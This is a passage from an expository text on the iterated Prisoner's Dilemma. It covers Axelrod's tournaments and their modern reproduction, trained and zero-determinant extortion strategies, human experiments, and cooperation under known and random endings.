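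The main change was that players no longer knew when a match would end, so they could not plan to defect in the last two rounds. The rules gave each round a 0.00346 chance of being the last, which corresponds to a discount factor of about 0.997. In practice, Axelrod drew five match lengths in advance and used them for every pair of programs. The matches averaged 151 rounds, and the longest was 308.

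Axelrod attributed tit-for-tat's success to its being nice, retaliatory, forgiving and clear. Its niceness keeps it from starting needless conflicts, and its retaliation gives partners little reason to keep trying to exploit it. Its forgiveness lets cooperation resume after a conflict, and its clarity makes it easy for partners to see that they will benefit from cooperating. Because tit-for-tat has all four qualities, its tournament results cannot confirm each explanation separately.

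Axelrod also asked whether tit-for-tat would continue to do well if successful programs became more common. He used the tournament scores to run an ecological simulation, which followed a population over many generations without introducing new programs. In each generation, a program's share of the population grew or shrank in proportion to how well it scored against the current mix. For example, suppose that a population starts with equal shares of unconditional cooperators, unconditional defectors and tit-for-tat players, and that matches last 200 rounds.

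| Generation | Always cooperate | Always defect | Tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 27% | 36% | 37% |
| 5 | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| 10 | 20% | 8% | 71% |

The defectors do well at first because they get 1,000 points from every unconditional cooperator. But their success makes the cooperators rarer, and the defectors get only about 200 points from each other and from tit-for-tat. Tit-for-tat gets most of its points from partners that also do well, so its share of the population keeps growing. In Axelrod's simulation with the actual entries, tit-for-tat also came to have the largest share.

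### Running the original programs again

The code for the first tournament is lost, but the Fortran programs submitted to the second survive. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got them to run on modern computers with minimal changes. Many of the programs make random choices, so luck could have affected the original result. To account for this, Knight and colleagues ran the tournament 25,000 times. They used the four match lengths that Axelrod published and inferred the fifth, 156, from the reported average.

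Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the runs, with an average score of 2.88 points a round. A program by Otto Borufsen won 31% and averaged 2.86, and seven other programs won the rest. Axelrod's tournament therefore had more than a one-in-three chance of producing a different winner.

Borufsen's program mostly plays tit-for-tat, but it tries to escape from runs of mutual defection and from cycles in which the players take turns exploiting each other. Every 25 rounds it also checks how often its partner has cooperated, and it switches to defecting if the partner seems random or mostly uncooperative. This addresses the weakness against RANDOM that lost tit-for-tat points in the first tournament.

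Forty of the 63 programs changed rank, but usually by only one to three places. The main exception near the top was Danny Champion's program, which fell from second to twelfth. Knight and colleagues found a bug in it that could carry its count of a partner's cooperative moves over into the next match, and they ran a corrected version. Nobody knows whether the bug affected the 1980 result.

The programs were also unusually cooperative. They cooperated 75% of the time on average, and the top ones cooperated almost perfectly with each other. Knight and colleagues attribute this to the entrants knowing that tit-for-tat had won the first tournament, which led many of them to write programs that resembled it or cooperated with it. Tit-for-tat's second victory is therefore not independent of its first.

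To see whether a different field would have changed the winner, they added strategies from Axelrod-Python, an open-source library for running these tournaments. When they added one strategy, tit-for-tat won with 177 of the 209 possible choices (85%). When they added two, three and four, it won 72%, 61% and 75% of the possible tournaments. These figures are not comparable with the 63% above, because here the researchers repeated matches to average out most of the luck, and the variation comes from which strategies were added. This is a fairly weak test, because adding a few strategies to the existing 63 leaves the field mostly unchanged.

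Knight and colleagues then introduced noise, giving each move a 1% chance of being flipped. Average cooperation fell from 0.75 to 0.65, and tit-for-tat lost its lead. The new winner cooperated 61% of the time, compared with 70% for tit-for-tat. Borufsen's program came tenth, still ahead of tit-for-tat. Mistakes hurt tit-for-tat's performance because it responds to them as if they were deliberate, a problem discussed in a later section. Knight and colleagues acknowledge that this test is somewhat unfair to the original entrants, many of whom would have designed more forgiving programs if they had expected noise.

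Tit-for-tat also narrowly lost its lead, falling to fourth, when the entries from Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin's 2012 tournament were added. Two relatives of tit-for-tat that are more forgiving came first and third, and Borufsen's program came second. The winner belongs to the zero-determinant family, which the next section covers.

### Strategies trained to win

People wrote all the programs in Axelrod's tournaments by hand. Axelrod (1987), in *The Evolution of Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, had a computer search for strategies instead. He considered strategies that choose each move based on the last three rounds. A list of 70 moves describes each strategy, with one move for each of the 64 possible three-round histories and 6 more that determine how the strategy starts. This gives 2⁷⁰ strategies, or about 10²¹, far too many to test individually.

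Axelrod used a genetic algorithm, which imitates evolution. It started with 20 random strategies and scored them against eight entries from the second tournament. He chose those eight because scores against them predicted scores against the whole field. Higher-scoring strategies produced more offspring, which combined moves from two parents with an occasional random change. After 50 generations, the typical strategy did about as well as tit-for-tat and made the same choice as tit-for-tat 95% of the time.

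In 11 of the 40 runs, however, the typical strategy did substantially better than tit-for-tat. These strategies defected in the first round, and sometimes in the second, to find out what kind of partner they had. They exploited the one representative that would tolerate it and "apologized" to most of the others to restore cooperation. Axelrod did not conclude that they were better in general, because they were adapted to a fixed set of eight opponents and, in an ecological simulation, would gradually eliminate the exploitable partner they depended on.

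Axelrod also ran ten simulations in which the evolving strategies played only each other. Cooperation declined at first, because few partners responded to it and defecting against unresponsive partners earns more points. After ten or twenty generations, some strategies began to reciprocate. They did well with one another without letting defectors exploit them for long, so they spread, and cooperation recovered.

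Later researchers had many more opponents to train against. Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, trained several kinds of program, including neural networks and lookup tables, against a large collection of strategies from Axelrod-Python. Most of the training used an evolutionary algorithm, usually to maximize average or total payoff. They then held a tournament of 176 strategies with 200 rounds a match and repeated it 50,000 times. Trained strategies took the top 11 places, and tit-for-tat won none of the repetitions.

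The best performer, which averaged 2.955 points a round, was a lookup table that chooses its move based on the partner's first two moves and both players' last two moves. Like the other top strategies, it was never the first to defect. It cooperated with strong partners, quickly retaliated against weaker ones that defected, and often outscored those weaker partners. The strategies that won the most matches, such as constant defection, again did poorly on points. So training programs purely for their own payoff made them conditionally cooperative, though many of the strategies they trained against punish defection.

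The trained strategies had an advantage because they had been trained against many of the strategies they later faced. Harper and colleagues note that the best settings depend on the pool of opponents. When they gave each move a 5% chance of reversal, DBS, a human-designed program for noisy games, came first in about three quarters of the tournaments. The next two places usually went to strategies trained with noise.

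Knight and colleagues combined the surviving programs from the second tournament with the Axelrod-Python library to make a field of 272 strategies. The best of Axelrod's entrants was Borufsen's program, which came 16th. Eleven of the 15 strategies ahead of it were trained. The old programs did better when there were mistakes, and the best of them came fifth with 1% noise and third with 5%. This suggests that some entrants had built in safeguards that were rarely needed in the friendly conditions of 1980.

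### Which strategies succeed across different fields

All these results come from a few particular fields. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma strategies*, sampled many fields instead. They drew between 3 and 195 strategies at random from a collection of 195, about 11,400 times. Each time, they held four tournaments: a standard one, one with noise, one in which matches ended at random, and one with both noise and random endings. This gave about 45,600 tournaments. No strategy did well in all four types, but the successful ones tended to share five properties:

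- They are nice when there is no noise or when matches are long.
- They reciprocate, but they punish more readily in short matches and forgive more readily when there is noise.
- They are a little envious, in that they will sometimes exploit a partner.
- They are clever. Complex strategies often did well, especially trained ones.
- They adapt to their environment. In most types of tournament, the winner cooperated about as often as the average participant.

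Axelrod advised players to avoid envy and cleverness. Tit-for-tat may have done well in the early tournaments because it copies its partners, which keeps its rate of cooperation close to theirs without any calculation.

The evidence for these properties is correlational. Glynatsi and colleagues fitted regressions that predict a strategy's rank from features of its behaviour, and these explained between 37% and 54% of the variation. Strategies that cooperated more often after a partner had exploited them ranked worse in every type of tournament. The estimated penalty was 0.06 in noisy tournaments and 0.30 in standard ones, on a scale where 0 is first place and 1 is last. The winners of noisy tournaments still forgave about half the time, so moderate forgiveness fits the results better than unlimited generosity.

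Tit-for-tat did respectably but not outstandingly across these random fields. An earlier paper, *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance* (Glynatsi and Knight, 2020), found that its median position in standard tournaments was 0.34 on the same scale, about a third of the way down the ranking.

A strategy's success in a tournament depends on the rules as well as on the other entrants. The 2004 tournament allowed each participant to submit several programs, and a team from Southampton University submitted 60 that could recognise one another. Most of them gave up points to help a few of the others, and three of the team's programs took the top places mainly because of this coordination rather than reciprocity.

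Even with fixed rules and no noise, no strategy is best against every partner. Grim trigger and a program that always cooperates make identical moves against a nice program, which scores 600 points against each over 200 rounds. A program that always defects scores 1,000 against the unconditional cooperator, 400 more than the nice program, but only 204 against grim trigger, 396 fewer. In a field of these two types, defecting therefore scores higher if at least half of the partners cooperate unconditionally, and being nice scores higher if slightly more than half play grim trigger. A tournament can measure which does better in a given field, but a designer who wants to use the result elsewhere still has to judge what partners the agent will meet there.

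## Conditional strategies that take more than an equal share

Two tit-for-tat players split the gains from cooperation equally. A player who reciprocates less fully can keep most of the gains, cooperating just often enough to make the partner's full cooperation worthwhile. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed how to do this with a rule that depends only on the previous round.

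### Fixing the relation between two payoffs

Suppose Ann and Bob play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma for a very long time. Ann's rule consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each outcome of the previous round: CC, CD, DC and DD, with her own move first. Let a and b be Ann's and Bob's average payoffs per round. Press and Dyson proved that Ann can choose her rule so that

αa + βb + γ = 0

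whatever Bob does. She chooses the numbers α, β and γ, subject to the limit that her four probabilities must lie between 0 and 1. Press and Dyson call these rules zero-determinant strategies, because in their proof the rule makes the determinant of a certain matrix zero.

Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, give a more elementary proof. It counts cooperation as 1 and defection as 0, and measures the change from Ann's move in each round to her chance of cooperating in the next. If she cooperated and her rule gives 11/13, the change is −2/13, and if she defected and it gives 7/26, the change is +7/26. The expected changes add up to the difference between her chance of cooperating at the end of the game and at the start. That difference is at most 1 in size, so in a long game the average change per round is close to zero.

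Suppose Ann picks her probabilities so that the change after each outcome equals α times her payoff in that round, plus β times Bob's, plus γ. The average of this quantity must then also be zero, which gives the equation above. Bob's behaviour affects how often each outcome occurs, but the equation holds whatever he does, even if he remembers more rounds, changes his strategy during the game or finds out Ann's rule.

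### An extortion rule with a factor of 3

Mutual defection gives each player 1, so a player's surplus is whatever it earns above 1. To extort Bob, Ann can make her surplus three times his:

a − 1 = 3(b − 1).

For each outcome, the table gives both players' surpluses and the change in Ann's chance of cooperating, which is her surplus minus three times Bob's, divided by 26. (Any divisor of 13 or more keeps the probabilities between 0 and 1.)

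| Last round (Ann, Bob) | Ann's surplus | Bob's surplus | Change | Ann's chance of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 2 | 2 | −4/26 | 11/13 |
| CD | −1 | 4 | −13/26 | 1/2 |
| DC | 4 | −1 | 7/26 | 7/26 |
| DD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If Bob always cooperates, only CC and DC occur. Ann switches from cooperating to defecting with probability 2/13 and back with probability 7/26, so she cooperates in an average of 7 out of every 11 rounds. Her average payoff is (7 × 3 + 4 × 5)/11 = 41/11, or about 3.73. Bob's is (7 × 3)/11 = 21/11, or about 1.91.

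Bob can do no better than this. In every outcome, three times Ann's payoff plus twice Bob's is at most 15, and it reaches 15 only when Bob cooperates, so their average payoffs a and b must satisfy 3a + 2b ≤ 15. Ann's rule makes a equal to 3b − 2, so b ≤ 21/11. If Bob always defects, he averages 1. He also averages 1 if he plays tit-for-tat, because tit-for-tat equalises the two averages and Ann's rule allows them to be equal only when both are 1.

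A larger factor gives Ann more and Bob less. With a factor of 5, Ann averages 3.94 and Bob 1.59 if Bob always cooperates. As the factor grows, Ann's average approaches 4.33, the upper limit in the folk theorem, and Bob's approaches 1, which leaves him almost no reason to cooperate. A factor of 1 gives equal payoffs, and tit-for-tat is one of the rules that enforce this equality.

Ann can also fix Bob's average at any value from 1 to 3. If she cooperates with probability 2/3 after CC, 0 after CD, 2/3 after DC and 1/3 after DD, Bob averages exactly 2 whatever he does. She cannot fix her own average in this way.

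Extortion fits the definition of reciprocity because Ann is more likely to cooperate after Bob has cooperated. It gives a selfish partner a reason to cooperate in every round, and the pair's joint payoff averages 5.64 points out of a possible 6. But Bob gets only about a quarter of the surplus. Self-interested reciprocity can therefore produce nearly all the gains from cooperation while dividing them unevenly, and the joint payoff alone does not show how they are divided.

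### Whether the extorter can hold out

Press and Dyson distinguish two kinds of partner. One adjusts its strategy to raise its own payoff without considering that Ann might change hers. In numerical experiments with a factor of 5, such a partner made small changes that improved its score, and in every run it ended up giving Ann the highest payoff her rule allows. Press and Dyson did not prove that this always happens.

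The other kind of partner realises that Ann might respond to resistance. The game then resembles the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other either accepts the split or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. If Bob refuses to cooperate, he loses 0.91 points a round and Ann loses 2.73. Refusing makes sense if it persuades her to offer better terms, but it is futile if she has fixed her rule and stopped paying attention.

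Ann also has a reason to abandon her rule once Bob cooperates whatever she does, because she can then get 5 a round by always defecting. Extortion and unconditional cooperation are not a Nash equilibrium, so extortion suits a player who can commit to it, such as a designer who fixes an agent's rule in advance.

### Extortion and generosity in populations

If Ann and Bob both use the rule with factor 3, each one's surplus must be three times the other's. That is possible only if both surpluses are zero, so they hold each other to mutual defection. Hilbe and colleagues point out that this limits how far extortion can spread, because the more extorters succeed, the more often they meet one another.

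A generous strategy reverses the terms. Ann now measures how far each player falls short of 3, the payoff from mutual cooperation, and accepts the larger shortfall:

3 − a = 3(3 − b).

One rule that enforces this always cooperates after CC and DC, and cooperates with probability 2/11 after CD and 4/11 after DD. If Bob always cooperates, both players get 3. If he always defects, he averages 2.23 and Ann 0.69, so defecting lowers his payoff but lowers Ann's more.

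When this generous player meets the extorter, both equations hold, so the extorter averages 2.5 and the generous player 1.5. But if everyone in a population of more than four plays everyone else, the generous strategy earns more on average, whether there is one extorter among generous players or one generous player among extorters. In the first case, the extorter averages 2.5, while the generous players get 3 from one another. In the second, the generous player averages 1.5, while the extorters get 1 from one another. In a group of three, a lone extorter's 2.5 beats the generous players' 2.25, because each generous player has only one other generous player to cooperate with.

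Hilbe and colleagues found a similar effect of population size in simulations where players tend to copy successful strategies and occasionally try new ones. With their parameter values, extortion did well only in populations of up to about ten. In larger populations it mostly served as a step from constant defection to cooperation. An extorter does as well against a constant defector as another constant defector would, so extorters can spread by chance among defectors, and more cooperative strategies can then replace the extorters.

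Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, followed populations of 100 that began with extortion and could switch to any other zero-determinant strategy. On average, they evolved to generosity. When the populations could adopt any strategy with a one-round memory, they spent more than 100 times longer near the most robust generous strategies than chance would predict. Those strategies are a tiny part of the range of possibilities, so the populations may still have spent most of their time elsewhere.

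A strategy can also be too generous. Stewart and Plotkin show that, if payoffs only weakly influence who gets copied, selection will not favour any newcomer over a generous strategy as long as the partner's shortfall is at least (N + 1)/(2N − 1) of the generous player's, where N is the population size. In a large population this is about half. Under the rule above, the partner's shortfall is only a third of the generous player's, so the rule does not meet this condition. This leaves it vulnerable to newcomers who cooperate with one another but defect on generous players. In each match between the two, the generous player's shortfall is three times the newcomer's. The newcomers do worse while they are rare but better once they make up more than a quarter of the population, and they may reach that share by chance.

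Extorters can do well even in large populations if they play only against members of a different population, because they then never play each other. Hilbe and colleagues simulated hosts and the symbionts that live inside them, with the symbionts evolving faster. The hosts evolved to extort and got more than 90% of the surplus on average. Evolving slowly worked like a commitment for the hosts, who gained by being slow to abandon their strategy.

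### Partners and rivals

Researchers now classify many reciprocal strategies as partners or rivals. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* (Murase and Baek, 2020) describes a rival as a strategy that never lets the other player do better. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues, 2024) defines a partner as a strategy that never defects first and can sustain full cooperation as a Nash equilibrium. A selfish player facing a partner does best by always cooperating.

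The table gives long-run averages for five strategies, with the strategy's own payoff first.

| Strategy | Against constant cooperation | Against constant defection | Against itself | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | Rival |
| Extortion, factor 3 | 3.73, 1.91 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | Rival |
| Tit-for-tat | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | Both, if the game never ends |
| Generous, factor 3 | 3, 3 | 0.69, 2.23 | 3, 3 | Partner |
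| Always cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 3, 3 | Neither |

Tit-for-tat can be both a partner and a rival only because a single early loss doesn't affect the average payoff of an endless game. In a game that eventually ends, a partner has to cooperate in the first round, and a rival cannot, because the other player might defect and stay ahead. Murase and Baek searched among strategies with longer memories and found some that, unlike tit-for-tat, are both partners and rivals even when players occasionally make mistakes.

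A self-interested player's choice between extortion and generosity depends on how people respond. Suppose everyone cooperates fully with a generous player, but some people refuse to cooperate with an extorter at all. A generous player gets 3. An extorter with factor 3 gets 3.73 from those who cooperate and 1 from those who refuse, so the extorter does better on average only if more than about 73% cooperate.

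### How people respond to extortion

Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, tested this with 60 students at the universities of Kiel and Hamburg. Each student played 60 rounds against one of four computer programs, without knowing how long the game would last or that the opponent was a program. The payoffs were 50, 30, 10 and 0 euro cents, ten times the usual payoffs.

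| Program | Students | Program's average if the student always cooperated (cents) | Program's actual average (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion, factor 3 | 16 | 37.3 | 19.2 |
| Extortion, factor 1.5 | 14 | 33.1 | 20.8 |
| Generous, factor 1.5 | 14 | 30 | 23.5 |
| Generous, factor 3 | 16 | 30 | 23.7 |

The extorting programs earned more than the students they played, but less than the generous programs. Students cooperated in 34.2% of rounds against extortion and 67.7% against generosity. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing extortion never cooperated, compared with one of the 30 facing generosity. Judging by their total earnings, students averaged about 13 cents a round against the stronger extorter and 28 cents against the more generous program.

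Against the stronger extorter, a student who cooperated 10 percentage points less often lost about 1.1 cents a round and cost the program 2.9. Hilbe and colleagues interpret the refusal to cooperate as punishment motivated by fairness, and more than half of the students reported afterwards that they had cared about equality. The researchers think slow learning is a less likely explanation, because the generous programs were just as complex and offered similar rewards for cooperating.

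However, similar long-run rewards can be harder to discover when playing against an extorting program than a generous one. The generous programs opened with cooperation and always cooperated again after a round of mutual cooperation. The extorting programs opened with defection and never cooperated after mutual defection, so a student had to accept a payoff of 0 at least once before seeing any benefit from cooperating.

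*Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016) later reported the opposite result when play lasted long enough and people knew they were facing a computer. After people learned the game, they cooperated about equally often with extorting and generous programs. More than half of the extorting programs ended up averaging more than the payoff from mutual cooperation. Longer play gives people time to learn, and knowing the opponent is a computer may make unfairness matter less, so this result doesn't settle which explanation applies to the students in Kiel and Hamburg.

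People also try to extort one another. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that players succeeded only in games where extortion was part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, their attempts made cooperation break down. This fits the point that an extorter who cannot commit will be tempted to take still more.

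Power over the partner can make extortion more profitable. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (2016), some players could replace a partner, who then could not earn anything for a while. Of the 29 players with this power, 13 cooperated less than their partners, and the researchers classed them as extorters. The extorters averaged 27.1 cents and their partners 16.1, while the other 16 players with this power averaged 22.1. The players chose how to behave, so some of the difference may come from the partners they happened to get.

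## Known endings and short horizons

Entrants to Axelrod's first tournament knew that every match would last 200 rounds, and two of the best programs defected in the last two. If both players are selfish and each expects the other to reason this way, a known ending can destroy cooperation in every round, however long the game is.

### Backward induction

Suppose Ann and Bob are selfish and know that they will play exactly ten rounds. In round ten, neither can be punished later, so both defect. In round nine, both know that they will defect in round ten whatever happens now, so they defect in round nine too. The same argument, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round. Ann and Bob therefore get 10 points each, instead of the 30 each they would have got by always cooperating.

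A series of best replies also shows how cooperation unravels. If Bob cooperates until Ann defects, Ann does best to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, which earns her 32 instead of 30. Expecting this, Bob does best to defect from round nine, which earns him 30 instead of the 28 he would get by waiting until round ten. Ann then does best to defect from round eight. Each step earns the player who takes it 2 more points, but once both defect from the first round, each earns 20 fewer points than if both had always cooperated.

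Constant defection is the only subgame-perfect outcome, and allowing threats that are not credible does not make cooperation sustainable. The worst a player can threaten is to hold the other to a payoff of 1 a round. A player in the last cooperative round can expect no more than that afterwards, so the threat does not deter defection.

### Random endings

Backward induction doesn't apply when the ending is random, because it has to start from a known last round. If δ is the chance of another round, the game lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, so tit-for-tat's threshold of δ = 2/3 corresponds to an average of three rounds. Two selfish players can sustain cooperation in such a game, but not in one that lasts exactly 200 rounds.

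A random ending can sustain cooperation because the players' prospects are the same in every round. A known upper limit on the number of rounds removes this advantage. If a game continues with probability 0.9 but never goes past round 100, both players will defect in round 100 if they reach it, so they will defect in round 99, and so on back to round 1.

Players must also be sure of the limit for the argument to work. According to *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma When the Number of Stages Is Not Commonly Known*, a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is enough to make cooperation possible. (Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.)

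### A small chance that the partner reciprocates

People often cooperate for much of a game with a known ending. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) showed in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* that selfish players could do the same if one of them has a slight doubt about whether the other is selfish. Suppose Bob thinks there is a small probability q that Ann can only play tit-for-tat. Otherwise she is selfish, and only she knows which is true.

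If a selfish Ann defects after Bob has cooperated, she reveals that she is not a tit-for-tat player. Backward induction then leads both to defect for the rest of the game, so she gets at most 5 points once and 1 point a round afterwards. With many rounds left, she does better by imitating tit-for-tat and getting 3 points a round.

Bob can cooperate until Ann first defects and then defect for good. With ten rounds left, this earns him 30 points if Ann plays tit-for-tat and at least 9 if she is selfish, since the worst she can do is defect at once. At q = 0.1 he expects at least 11.1 points, compared with 10.4 if he always defects and a selfish Ann does too. This strategy is therefore better for him even if he expects a selfish Ann to defect immediately, and he has more reason to use it because she will imitate tit-for-tat.

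Kreps and colleagues prove an upper limit on the number of rounds in which anyone defects, which depends on q but not on the length of the game. They also show that, in any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on, nobody defects until fairly near the end. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, their formula guarantees cooperation while more than 3 + 6/q rounds remain. At q = 0.1 that is 63 rounds, so the players cooperate for at least the first 937 rounds of a 1,000-round game.

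The formula is loose, as the paper acknowledges. At q = 1, when Bob is certain that Ann plays tit-for-tat, it allows for defection in the last nine rounds, although he would defect only in the last one. In a ten-round game, it does not guarantee any cooperation unless q is above 86%.

The doubt can be quite indirect. Suppose Ann is selfish and Bob knows it, but Ann is not sure that he knows. She may still imitate tit-for-tat, hoping to deceive him, and he may play along because he gains from it too. Doubt is less effective if the players only suspect each other of enjoying mutual cooperation. Both players must then have this doubt for cooperation to be possible, and constant defection remains an equilibrium.

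### Experiments with random endings

Experimenters can create a random ending by telling people the probability that each round will be followed by another. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2018) pools data from experiments of this kind, covering 2,415 people in 15 papers and 32 combinations of δ and payoffs, including some one-round games. Each person played at least seven matches, so they could learn from experience.

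The table gives Dal Bó and Fréchette's estimates of how often people cooperate in the first round of a match, for payoffs equivalent to 4, 3, 1 and 0. These are predictions from a model fitted to all the experiments.

| Match | δ = 0.105 (1.1 rounds on average) | δ = 0.5 (2 rounds) | δ = 0.895 (9.5 rounds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 55% | 62% |
| Seventh | 30% | 49% | 69% |
| Fifteenth | 20% | 50% | 81% |

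The prospect of future rounds has little effect on beginners and a large effect on experienced players. This probably explains why experiments in the 1970s and 1980s, in which people played only one match in each condition, found weak effects.

The survey also compares the equilibrium and risk-dominance thresholds (1/2 and 3/5 with the usual payoffs).

| First-round cooperation | Match 1 | Match 7 | Match 15 |
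|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation cannot be an equilibrium | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| Cooperation can be an equilibrium | 51% | 49% | 53% |
| Cooperation is not risk dominant | 36% | 16% | 20% |
| Cooperation is risk dominant | 54% | 56% | 63% |

Risk dominance separates high cooperation rates from low ones somewhat better. When cooperation is an equilibrium but not risk dominant, people cooperate about as rarely as in one-round games. But risk dominance does not guarantee cooperation. At δ = 0.875, 86% of players cooperated in the first round of the seventh match when T was 3.67 and S was 0.33 (with R and P rescaled to 3 and 1). In two other experiments with the same δ, where S was −3 and −6, no more than 35% did, although cooperation was risk dominant in both.

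A better guide is the probability given in an earlier section, the lowest chance of a reciprocating partner at which reciprocating is worthwhile. Among experienced players, cooperation rises as this probability falls, but only where cooperation is risk dominant. The distance between δ and the risk-dominance threshold predicts cooperation about as well. In the existing experiments the two measures are so closely correlated (−0.92) that their effects cannot be separated. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko, writing after the survey appeared, still consider it unclear what exactly determines cooperation in these games.

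People do at least use the kinds of strategies that the theory requires. Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that most players used constant defection, grim trigger or tit-for-tat in 15 of 17 treatments. People also seem to learn from experience what kind of partner to expect. They were 12 percentage points more likely to start by cooperating if their previous partner had done so, even though they were usually matched with someone new.

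In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005), Dal Bó compared games that ended at random with games of a fixed length equal to the random games' expected length, to test whether an uncertain ending matters as well as the number of rounds. People cooperated significantly more when the ending was random. The survey also cites a public good experiment that found no difference in average contributions, although contributions fell more sharply towards a known end.

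### Experiments with known endings

The same measure of doubt applies to games of fixed length. With the usual payoffs, a player choosing between grim trigger and constant defection in a game of H rounds should choose grim trigger if the partner will do so with probability at least 1/(2H − 3). This threshold is 20% for four rounds and about 6% for ten, the same as in randomly ending games with those average lengths. However, the comparison leaves out another strategy that a known ending allows, cooperating at first and defecting near the end.

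*Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2018) reports an experiment designed with this measure. Students played 20 or 30 matches, each with a randomly chosen partner, and each match lasted four or eight rounds. On the usual scale, the "easy" payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and −1.83, and the "difficult" ones were 9, 3, 1 and −4.67. The table shows how often students cooperated from the 16th match on.

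| Game | All rounds | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult, four rounds | 9% | 20% | 3% |
| Difficult, eight rounds | 33% | 57% | 4% |
| Easy, four rounds | 21% | 45% | 4% |
| Easy, eight rounds | 55% | 88% | 3% |

The researchers chose the payoffs so that cooperation is worthwhile under the same amount of doubt about a partner in the difficult eight-round game and the easy four-round game. First-round cooperation did not differ significantly between the two games over the experiment. This is evidence against the common view that people cooperate more in longer games because they cannot reason back through so many rounds. A longer game seems to help mainly by making successful cooperation more valuable, while the loss from trusting the wrong partner stays the same.

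Many beginners switched back and forth between cooperating and defecting, but with practice most came to cooperate conditionally up to some round and defect from then on. In the easy eight-round game, the share of play that fitted this pattern rose from 57% in the first match to 89% in the last. As a result, fewer people defected early. But among pairs who cooperated in the first round, the most common point of first defection moved about one round earlier for every ten matches played.

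These two effects can make earlier experiments appear to conflict. Embrey and colleagues reanalysed five of them and found that average cooperation rose with experience in games of more than eight rounds and fell in games of fewer than eight. In the ten-round games of *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Andreoni and Miller, 1993), first-round cooperation rose from 36% to 86%, while last-round cooperation fell from 14% to zero. Andreoni and Miller had set out to test Kreps and colleagues' model and concluded that it predicted behaviour well.

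Embrey and colleagues then fitted a learning model to each student and simulated many more matches. In the easy eight-round game, first-round cooperation was declining slowly but still above 80% after 1,000 matches. In the other three games it soon fell below 10%. Nachbar found a similar pattern in simulated evolution in *Evolution in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, where partial cooperation can last a long time before defectors eliminate it.

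Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (2017), in *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, ran a much longer experiment. Their 94 participants played up to 400 ten-round games online over 20 weekdays, with payoffs equivalent to 5, 3, 1 and −1. At first, defection spread from the last round to earlier ones, as expected. After about seven days it stopped spreading, and overall cooperation stayed above 84% throughout the experiment.

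The researchers attribute this to 36 participants, about 40%, whom they call resilient cooperators. In at least 80% of their games after the first week, these people cooperated until their partner defected, although they earned less than the others every day from the second day on. The other 58 gradually settled on defecting in one of the last few rounds. In a simulation with no resilient cooperators, selfish learners defected earlier and earlier until they were defecting from the first round. When 40% of the agents were resilient, defection stayed within the last few rounds for at least 4,000 games. The critical share of resilient agents was about 10%.

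Embrey and colleagues are less optimistic about the effect of such people, because removing the most cooperative students from their simulations sped up unravelling only a little. The disagreement depends partly on whether resilient cooperators ever stop cooperating. Mao and colleagues' simulation assumes that they don't, while their experiment shows only that many kept cooperating for 20 days. Their participants could also have guessed that they were meeting the same people repeatedly, which may have encouraged cooperation. In either case, the selfish majority's cooperation depended on partners who sacrificed money, so the result does not show that purely selfish players would sustain cooperation up to a known ending.

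### How many further interactions an agent needs

For a designer whose agent plays tit-for-tat, the relevant δ is the partner's. With the usual payoffs and a random ending, the partner must expect an average of at least two more rounds after the current one to have reason to cooperate. If the partner also values each later round 10% less than the one before, the chance of continuing must be at least 0.74, which means an average of nearly three more rounds. The partner must expect more rounds when the temptation to defect is greater, about 25 with payoffs of 50, 1, −1 and −50 and without that discounting.

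These are minimums for a partner who is certain that the agent reciprocates. A partner who is unsure needs a longer horizon, and the experiments suggest leaving a wide margin. All of this assumes that the partner takes the horizon into account. Language models often fail to do so, as a later section describes.

If the ending is known, a visible commitment can sustain cooperation in place of patience. Suppose a selfish partner knows that the agent will play tit-for-tat for ten rounds whatever happens. The partner does best to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, so the agent gets 27 points and the partner 32. Two selfish agents who can reconsider in each round, and know this about each other, get 10 each. The commitment is worthwhile even in a two-round game, where the agent gets 3 points instead of 2. But if the partner doubts the commitment, it may defect earlier, and the agent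 will get less.

In a one-round game, δ is 0 and committing to tit-for-tat gains nothing. The agent has no past behaviour to respond to and cannot respond to the partner's current move, so it cooperates. A selfish partner defects, and the agent gets 0 instead of the 1 it would have got by defecting. Reciprocity can influence a selfish partner only if the partner expects a later response, either in another meeting or later in the same one, so a single meeting with many steps can leave room for it.

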